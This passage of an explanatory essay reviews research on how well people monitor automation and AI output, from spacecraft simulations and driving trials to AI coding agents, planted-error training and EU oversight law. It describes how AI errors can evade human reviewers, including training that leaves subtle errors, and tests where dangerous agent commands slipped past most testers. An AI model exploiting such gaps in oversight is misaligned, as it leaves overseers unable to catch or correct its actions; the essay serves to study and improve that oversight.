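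However, the person seldom knows the true error rate. They would need to see about 1,150 correct cases in a row to be 95% sure that the rate was below that break-even point. Someone who stops checking after 50 good answers is probably taking a larger risk than they realise. They also can't learn much from the machine's record about how it will handle an unfamiliar kind of case, or how it will perform after a software update.

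People can fairly be called complacent if they check less often than this kind of reasoning supports. The 1993 experiment is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of complacency, because it measured which failures people caught, not how often they checked or should have checked. Researchers in Berlin later ran a stronger test, recording every check and comparing the results with a standard set in advance. They used a simulated spacecraft in which people had to click on a reading to see it.

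### Watching the road and still hitting the obstacle

Car makers often respond to inattention by making sure that drivers look at the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether this is enough. In three experiments on a test track, 106 drivers supervised a car that steered, kept its speed and followed another car very precisely. After half an hour, the car in front swerved around a stationary dummy car or a bag of garbage in the lane. The driver then had about three seconds to react.

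In two of the experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle. The researchers told these drivers that they were responsible for supervising the car and had to step in when necessary. About a week earlier, some had also received classroom training, with videos, on the car's limits and the situations to watch for. When drivers looked away, the car reminded them to watch the road, and one version of the reminder also required them to keep their hands on the wheel.

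The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, when required, their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act. In one experiment the car drifted out of its lane after 15 minutes, but it had driven itself well for most of the half-hour, and the drivers expected it to deal with the obstacle too.

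The drivers all worked for Volvo Cars, which ran the study, so they may have trusted the car more than other people would, although none had jobs connected with automated driving. With only 76 drivers, the true crash rate for people like them could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Nobody met the obstacle while driving by hand, so we can't tell from the experiments how many drivers would have hit it without automation.

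*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a driving simulator study, compared driving by hand with Level 2 driving, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. When hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road appeared, supervising drivers braked or steered significantly later than people driving by hand, and came closer to a collision. Most people driving by hand acted before the hazard forced them to. But supervising drivers did not generally take longer to look at the hazard. The only statistically significant difference in when drivers first looked involved a pedestrian who never stepped out, and it was probably due to chance, according to the paper.

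Where a driver looks is therefore weak evidence of how well they are supervising the car. These drivers had noticed the object, and most could surely have said what it was. They failed to respond because they expected the car to deal with it. More practice at recognising obstacles would not have changed that expectation. To change it, a driver might need to see the car fail to brake for an obstacle.

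### Letting people experience a missed alarm

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not solve the problem. It also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. However, some experiments suggest that letting people see a machine fail can at least reduce both problems.

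In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Faults such as a leaking valve occurred occasionally. An automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair, which the participant then carried out. Participants could also check tank levels, gas flows and recent trends to see whether the aid was right or had overlooked something. They had to click to see each reading, which appeared for only ten seconds.

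The 24 participants were engineering students, and the researchers excluded one for not following instructions. They all first practised finding and managing faults by hand. Then they trained with the aid, after a warning that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly throughout this training for half of them, but for the other half it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they knew it had.

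In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly. It missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Result in the test | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid overlook faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault the aid overlooked | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault the aid overlooked | 22% | 18% |
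| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Most people who had only been warned were unprepared for the first fault the aid overlooked. Those who had seen it overlook faults in training checked more readings and usually caught the fault. By the second overlooked fault, the two groups did about equally well, so the warned group seems to have learned much the same lesson from a single failure during the test. Learning it in training is safer, because a missed fault there hurts nobody.

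However, the experience did not help people catch the wrong diagnosis. By then, both groups had had the chance to see the aid overlook two faults in the test, and one group had seen it miss two more in training. About three-quarters still followed its wrong advice. On average, people checked only 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis before accepting it, and the two groups did not differ in this. Bahner and colleagues concluded that people had lost trust in the aid's alarms but not in its diagnoses.

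A person can reasonably save effort by distrusting only an aid's weaker function, since an aid can be bad at noticing faults but good at identifying them. This becomes dangerous when they judge one function only by their experience with the other. Bahner and colleagues also point out that distrust spread from one function of a system to another in an earlier study by Muir and Moray, so people may not always judge the functions separately.

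Each group had only about a dozen people, so the percentages are rough, but the effect on the first overlooked fault is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. In training, however, the aid had overlooked one fault in five, which is very different from a machine that fails once in 1,000 cases. People may have checked more simply because they had learned that failures were common.

### Letting people experience wrong advice

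The same laboratory had already tried the opposite kind of training. Bahner and colleagues describe how Manzey, Bahner and Hüper let some trainees experience false diagnoses and gave others only a warning. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they did not check the system more while the aid reported no fault, which is when an overlooked fault would matter. In a journal article about this kind of training, the three researchers recommended it to reduce complacency but said that it might not eliminate the problem.

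In a study published in 2016, a team led from the University of Fribourg in Switzerland trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar process-control simulation. Some trained with a fully reliable automatic system, some with one that detected faults but misdiagnosed them, and some with one that failed to detect them. A week later, everyone took a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure.

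People who had trained with the system that missed faults relied on it very heavily when it gave a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned that it was unreliable only when it was silent, and so trusted it when it reported a fault. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than faults the system missed. The groups' levels of trust also differed after training, but those differences disappeared during the test.

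In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) treat missing advice and wrong advice as separate problems. Missing advice exposes complacency, because the person has not been watching closely enough to notice the problem without it. Wrong advice triggers automation bias. A wrong diagnosis also gives the person a ready-made explanation, whereas with no diagnosis they have to work one out from the evidence.

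Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, showed that experiencing a failure does help people deal with wrong advice if the earlier failure was also wrong advice. They had 88 engineering students use a newer version of the spacecraft simulation. Half got a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving a wrong diagnosis at the end. The table shows how many students followed that final wrong diagnosis.

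| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the wrong advice, compared with 4.5% of those who had. In an exact test, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was about one in twenty, so the result is promising but not firm. The two students who followed the advice despite an earlier failure had both seen 20 correct diagnoses in between. The effect of the earlier failure might have been fading, but two people are too few to tell.

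The students' trust changed much as Laplace's rule would suggest. It fell sharply after the first wrong diagnosis and recovered slowly as the aid diagnosed more faults correctly, but never reached the level of students who had seen no failure. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered. Over the whole two hours, students in the longer sessions who had experienced an early failure checked 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. The more thorough students took no longer to reach a decision.

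The results gave less support to the idea that people steadily check less as successes accumulate. Students' checking did not reliably decline over the two hours, and they were no more likely to follow wrong advice after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. Two hours may be too short to produce the habits of someone who has used a reliable machine for years.

Eleven students followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis. Six of them had skipped at least one necessary reading, but the other five had looked at everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong. When Reichenbach and colleagues questioned the students straight afterwards, four of these five seemed to have taken in little of what they had looked at. That leaves at most one student who understood that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

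So a rule that people must open every relevant reading before accepting a diagnosis would not have helped those four. They checked the readings without doing the comparison that makes checking useful, much as drivers can watch an obstacle without concluding that they need to brake. It might help to have people predict a reading before they open it, so that they have something to compare it with, but none of these experiments tried that.

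Students who had experienced no failure followed wrong advice much less often in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues than in the one by Bahner and colleagues (20% compared with about 74%). The simulations were similar, but Reichenbach and colleagues had required their students to pass a test of finding and managing faults without the aid. Perhaps people who can diagnose a fault themselves find it easier to check a machine's diagnosis. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is uncertain, but it would be simple to test.

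These results suggest that training can reduce automation bias. They do not quite contradict the review's claim that training can't prevent it, since a few people still followed wrong advice after experiencing some. Training mostly helps with the kind of failure that people have experienced, so Bahner and colleagues recommend including failures of every function of the system. Trainers can include only failures that somebody has thought of. Because differences in trust can disappear within a three-hour test, people may also need to keep experiencing failures after training, as baggage screeners do with planted weapon images.

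### What happens to the watcher's own skill

Training with failures relies on people still being able to do the job well enough to know when the machine is wrong. More automation may weaken that ability. Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 studies of different degrees of automation and found that more automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and less able to recover when something went wrong. Skraaning and Jamieson tested for this pattern in their own study and did not find it, though a critic has attributed that result to the limitations of their method.

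Those studies mostly concern how people perform while using automation, but people who use it for months may also become worse at working without it. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the AI.

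The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

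The share of examinations without AI that found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. If the doctors had lost that much skill in three months, it would be a serious drawback of using the AI.

The study can't show that they had, because it compared two periods and other things may have changed between them. Critics pointed out that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas, for reasons that age and sex don't capture.

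The examinations with AI make this second explanation harder to dismiss. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a smaller share than they had found without help before the AI arrived. If the AI helped at all, something else must have lowered the rate in the second period. Doctors may have lost enough skill to outweigh the AI's help, but a heavier workload or healthier patients could also explain the drop.

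Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone used to the AI's help may search less carefully without it, and could recover as soon as they realised this. Lost skill would take longer to regain. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for several months, then have all of them examine similar patients without it. Testing them again after some weeks of unaided work would help to show whether they had lost skill or were searching less carefully.

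The doctors were also looking for something fairly common, so the result does not show what would happen with a very rare event. It is still relevant to how people learn what is normal, because doctors learn what a healthy bowel looks like by searching it, and those who wait for the AI to mark something may search less.

Casner and colleagues' 2014 study of manual flying suggests that pilots' mental skills are more at risk than their physical ones. The researchers had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about. The physical skills held up even in pilots who said they seldom practised them. Pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and working out the next navigation step. They also had trouble recognising that an instrument system had failed, which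 is the closest the study came to a rare failure.

This partly contradicts Bainbridge's expectation that an operator who only monitors will lose physical skill. Pilots may differ from her plant operators because they learn to fly by hand long before they use much automation, and still fly by hand for part of most flights. They have far less reason to track their position in their heads, because a map constantly shows it.

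Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on the mental tasks. The study can't show which caused which, because pilots who find navigation hard may also be more willing to leave it to the machine. To stay engaged, a pilot could work out when the aircraft should reach the next waypoint and then check whether it arrives then. That would give the pilot the quick feedback that a sense of what is normal depends on, while the automation stays on.

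## What does this imply for people who supervise AI systems?

People who review an AI system's work have much the same problem as pilots and plant operators. Errors are rare, so most checks turn up nothing. But some of what helps a plant operator detect failures is harder to apply to AI. A failing pump runs hot, whereas a wrong answer from a language model can read just like a right one. The pump also behaves much as it did last year, while a developer may have replaced the model several times since then.

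### Errors that look like good work

A sense of what is normal helps people catch a failure only if the failure looks abnormal. A language model writes fluent, orderly text whether or not the content is true, so a court case it invents usually has a plausible name and date. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, describes a legal filing that cited non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court caught the error, and the court relied on the cases in its order.

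The paper also cites research on clinical summaries written by language models, which found invented material in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. Omissions can be especially hard to see, because everything on the page may be true. To notice one, the reader has to know what the summary should contain, as the cruiser commander knew which messages he should have been receiving.

Training an AI model may also make its remaining errors harder to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI for safety research, points out that developers train models partly on human feedback. People mark down the errors they notice, so the errors that survive tend to be the kind they overlook.

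Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55 of the 100. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often people notice it, 5 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones remain. The reviewer now catches 12 or 13 of the 45, or about 28%. Fewer errors get through (about 33 instead of 45), but the share that the reviewer catches has roughly halved. Developers can also remove errors with automatic tests, which don't depend on what people notice, so this problem should be worst in work that only people can judge.

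### When the model changes

Reviewers can learn how a system tends to behave by using it, but a new version may behave differently. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial AI system for reading mammograms, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Transpara scores the cancer risk of each examination from 1 to 10. Radiologists working without it had found 737 cancers in these examinations. Another 200 were interval cancers, which were found within two years after a screening that had not detected them.

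The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. The number of interval cancers with the top score barely changed, from 90 to 89, but 23 had gained that score and 24 had lost it.

Across both kinds of cancer, the newer version scored 159 cancers below 10, and 35 of these (22%) had scored 10 with the older version. A radiologist who had learned from experience which cancers the older version tended to miss might have had no reason to expect trouble with those 35. An update can therefore make a system more accurate overall while making some of what its users have learned about it wrong.

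### Teaching people where a model errs

Trainers can try to tell people where a model is likely to go wrong. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues developed a method that grouped the cases a model got wrong, described each group in words and taught the descriptions to users. The training helped people classify images with an AI's assistance, but it did not help people answer exam questions with the language model GPT-3.5.

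Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the training had failed with the language model. They used two measures to decide whether a group of cases was worth teaching:

coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all of its errors

error ratio = the model's errors in the group ÷ its correct answers in the group

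The minimum error ratio was 0.5, which means that the model got at least one case in three wrong in each group. In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one needed, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so someone who never used GPT-4o for that skill would still have met almost nine-tenths of its errors. Both models are now old, and a more accurate model may have no group that reaches this threshold.

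Poor descriptions may explain part of the earlier failure. Stringham and colleagues tested automatic ways of describing a model's weak areas, and Mozannar's method recovered the known ones only moderately well. Giving a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common often worked better.

The choice of measure also mattered. Mozannar's team had tested whether people answered more questions correctly, but a person can know that an AI is unreliable on a question without knowing the answer. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each question in a set, then had them study descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judge the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting where the AI would fail. The study had no comparison group that judged the questions twice without the training, so part of the gain may have come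 from seeing the questions a second time.

The training also misled people about some subjects. Their accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. They seem to have matched some questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. A reviewer who makes this mistake may trust the AI on tasks it does poorly.

Knowing about weak areas can still save effort when errors are rare. Suppose an AI gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and 35 of the errors fall in an area with only 5,000 answers. A reviewer who could check only 5% of the answers would come across 35 errors by checking that area, but only about 5 by picking answers at random. More than 99% of the answers in that area are right, though, so the reviewer would still be searching for rare errors. The other 65 errors are in answers that the reviewer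 now has a reason to think are safe. They probably include the least typical failures, since a short description can cover only what many errors have in common.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

There is little evidence on whether people catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as those errors become rarer. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a 2026 experiment with 577 people, an AI tool for drawing diagrams made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but this does not show how many errors they would have caught. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of an AI's early suggestions made no meaningful difference to how well people reviewed its work.

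People miss many AI errors even when errors are common. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats such decisions as signal detection, where accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. The 77% and 61% rates then give a d′ of only about 0.5, so people could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. Both rates come from a subset of low-confidence questions, and people may do better on ordinary ones.

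Professional experience doesn't fully protect people from an AI's mistakes either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but 45.5% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions were not rare in that experiment. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports a similar drop, and a fall in sensitivity, when people used an AI aid that was sometimes wrong to compare faces.

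*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed picture from programming. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two more, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

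Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

| When the silent defect appeared | Defects fixed |
|---|---|
| In the first three tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| In the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
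| Straight after a task with a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After a visible failure and then a correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

The improvement between the first two rows suggests that feedback on missed errors helps, but practice could also explain it because everyone received the feedback. The last two rows suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly, though this comparison is much less certain because only six people contributed to the last row. Overall, people caught about the same share of silent defects before and after seeing a visible failure.

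Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't show how much longer they spent checking. Those who missed defects had often checked only in a general way or had misread evidence that the code was wrong. The students who looked at every reading and still followed the spacecraft aid's false diagnosis made a similar mistake.

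Silent defects appeared in a third of the tasks, so this experiment does not show how well people would supervise an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks. If the low-prevalence effect applies, they would probably catch an even smaller share of the failures.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, though they may do so because they prefer another approach rather than because they found an error.

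Anthropic tested detection more directly with 1,053 paid testers in a mock coding environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. We would expect this decline if people learn that requests are nearly always safe, but it could also come from tiredness, or from fast, careless testers getting through more requests.

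A classifier, a separate AI check on the agent's commands, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Adding the testers' decisions would have stopped only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, whereas testers refused 15% of those that it blocked. Human review was least effective on the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, probably because these also looked less suspicious to people.

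Anthropic used this study to support its decision to stop asking for approval by default. The testers weren't risking their own code, so real users might be more careful. The company also does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so we can't tell whether the decline came from poorer sensitivity or a stricter criterion. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

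Many users already let AI agents act without approving each step. The Decoder reports that, in data Anthropic released in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. They may be focusing on the moments that need their attention, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many harmful actions they caught or missed.

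A better display doesn't necessarily make review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a detailed log of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

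### Would planted errors help?

A company could insert known errors into the AI output that its staff review, much as airports plant weapon images in X-rays of bags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers report what share of such planted errors get past both their automatic monitors and their human reviewers.

None of these studies of AI output tests whether planted errors would also make reviewers better at catching real ones. The closest evidence comes from people labelling medical images without an AI's help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 users of a labelling app look for cancerous white blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and users received feedback only on those. In every group, 20% of the other images showed cancerous cells.

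When 20% of the known images were cancerous too, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the other images. When half of the known images were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The mix of known images changed the users' criterion, as bursts of common targets did in the baggage experiments. Prizes depended only on the known images, which gave users a good reason to adapt to that mix.

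Errors planted to train reviewers of AI output would have to resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested how many of the errors AI systems could find. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak notes that nobody knows how these errors compare with the errors in real papers. A company could instead plant its AI's past mistakes, but it would only have the ones somebody had caught. Reviewers might then get better at finding errors that were already fairly easy to find.

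The errors planted for reviewers to find would have to vary, since people who practised on one rare target did not get better at finding another. A good set would include invented facts, faulty reasoning, missing information and actions nobody asked for. Reviewers would need feedback straight after each error, especially when they missed it. The company would have to replace the set when a new model began to fail in new ways.

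A company that plants errors would also need a reliable way to remove them all before anyone used the output. Suppose a team reviews 50,000 outputs a year, 50 of which contain a real error, and the company plants errors in another 1,000. If planting raises the share of real errors caught from 50% to 70%, ten fewer real errors get through. But reviewers also miss 30% of the planted errors, or 300 a year. If the removal system fails on 1% of those, three planted errors get through, and the company still gains. If it fails on 4%, 12 get through, and planting does more harm than good. The safest arrangement is to plant errors only in copies that nobody can publish or run.

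A convincing trial would randomly assign reviewers to check output with or without planted errors, then compare how many real errors each group caught and how much correct work each group wrongly flagged. Since real errors are rare and reviewers miss some of them, experts would have to recheck a large sample of the output to find out how many there were.

### What European law expects of overseers

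Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to watch for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override or ignore it, and stop the system.

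A 2026 amendment postponed these rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

Overseers may find it hard to watch for anomalies when a wrong answer is fluent or an update has changed how the system behaves.

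Knowing about over-reliance also helps less than the law might suggest. Bahner and colleagues only warned some students about an aid's failures, and most of those students missed the first fault the aid overlooked. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's biases, but people who were warned about the AI they used still made more errors than people who did the task without it.

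Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objected more broadly in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms assume an ability that people mostly lack. Such policies can do harm by making a flawed system seem safe and shifting the blame for its errors onto the person who was supposed to catch them. Green wanted institutions to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

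Defenders of oversight can answer that the ability to catch errors depends on the task. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants readily noticed faulty code when a failed check pointed to it, and better programmers caught more of the defects that no check flagged. Article 14 also places its main duty on the system's design, so it does not leave people to find every error unaided. However, it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must be able to catch, so a company could meet its wording without knowing whether its reviewers catch any.

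Testing the reviewers would fill that gap. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes "fictional human oversight", in which a person officially reviews an AI system but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to change what happens. It recommends testing whether reviewers have these things instead of treating a reviewer's presence as proof of control. Replying this way means accepting much of Green's argument, because the institution then has to demonstrate its oversight. A researcher on AI in education says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that, in practice, whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

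The evidence behind the objection also has limits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. People checking an AI's work on their own code or patients might do better than laboratory volunteers because they know the material well, or worse because they have seen the AI succeed hundreds of times.

### Training reviewers or changing the job

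*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a person may miss a problem. The signs may not be available in time, or the person may fail to notice them. Training can help only with the second. An organisation can also change the job so that catching errors depends less on a person noticing something rare.

Even small changes to how people report errors can affect how many they catch. When Beck and colleagues required people to type a corrected value for each error they reported, people made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. In signal detection terms, the extra typing makes a false alarm more work, so people want more evidence before reporting an error. A button that flags a problem without requiring a correction would cost less than another hour of training and might catch more errors.

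It may also help if people make their own decision before they see the AI's. The face-matching study mentions preliminary evidence that people who do this rely less on wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* goes further and recommends having the person and the AI judge each case separately, then combining their judgements. Both arrangements require the person to do the whole task, which loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. But they also give the person regular practice, which might help prevent the possible loss of skill raised in the colonoscopy study.

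Adding more people does not always reduce misses. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of cells were cancerous. Majority votes of seven students missed slightly more, because a majority usually repeats an error that most people make. If supervisors acted on any single report, they would miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms.

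Epping and colleagues had more success when they corrected the answers afterwards. Some of their app users gave the probability that each cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. Users tended to give cancerous cells too low a probability, so the researchers adjusted the figures with a formula:

ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) = α × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, and the images with known answers supply the values of α and β. For example, if α were 1 and β were 1.5, a stated probability of 30% would become 66%. The researchers applied the correction to each person's answers and again to the average of nine people's answers. In the groups where 20% of the known images were cancerous, combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The corrected averages missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. The correction reduced misses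 without changing how people looked at the cells. It may not work for AI errors unlike any in the known set, because it is based on the examples in that set.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for redesign comes from a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared the usual reading of each mammogram by two radiologists with a process in which an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

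| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The hit rate rose without an increase in false alarms, so the new arrangement was better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. By the equal-width formula, d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. The new arrangement also required less reading by radiologists. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, although the trial showed that the new arrangement was not substantially worse on this measure.

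Part of the benefit may come from how the AI divides the work. The Norwegian data come from the same AI system that the Swedish trial used, so they show how such a division changes prevalence. With the older version of the system, about 6.1% of the examinations with the top score came from women with a screen-detected or interval cancer, compared with about 0.2% of the others. If a hospital sent only the top-scoring tenth to two radiologists, they would see far more cancers per examination than in ordinary screening. That should make them more willing to report a cancer, and the second reading would go to the examinations where it was most likely to help.

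The same division could make the AI's misses harder to catch. A cancer with a low score would go to a single radiologist, in a group where cancer was about a quarter as common as in screening overall. That rarity and the radiologist's trust in the low score would both make a miss more likely.

The trial compared two complete ways of organising screening, so its main results do not show how often radiologists corrected the AI. Radiologists may have accepted a low score for some of the missed cancers and dismissed a high score for others. Some may have been too small for anyone to see. Researchers could start to separate these cases by looking up the AI's score for each interval cancer and asking independent radiologists, who did not know the score, to reread the original mammogram. Counting the low-scoring cancers that those radiologists could see would show how often the AI had missed something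 that a person might have caught.
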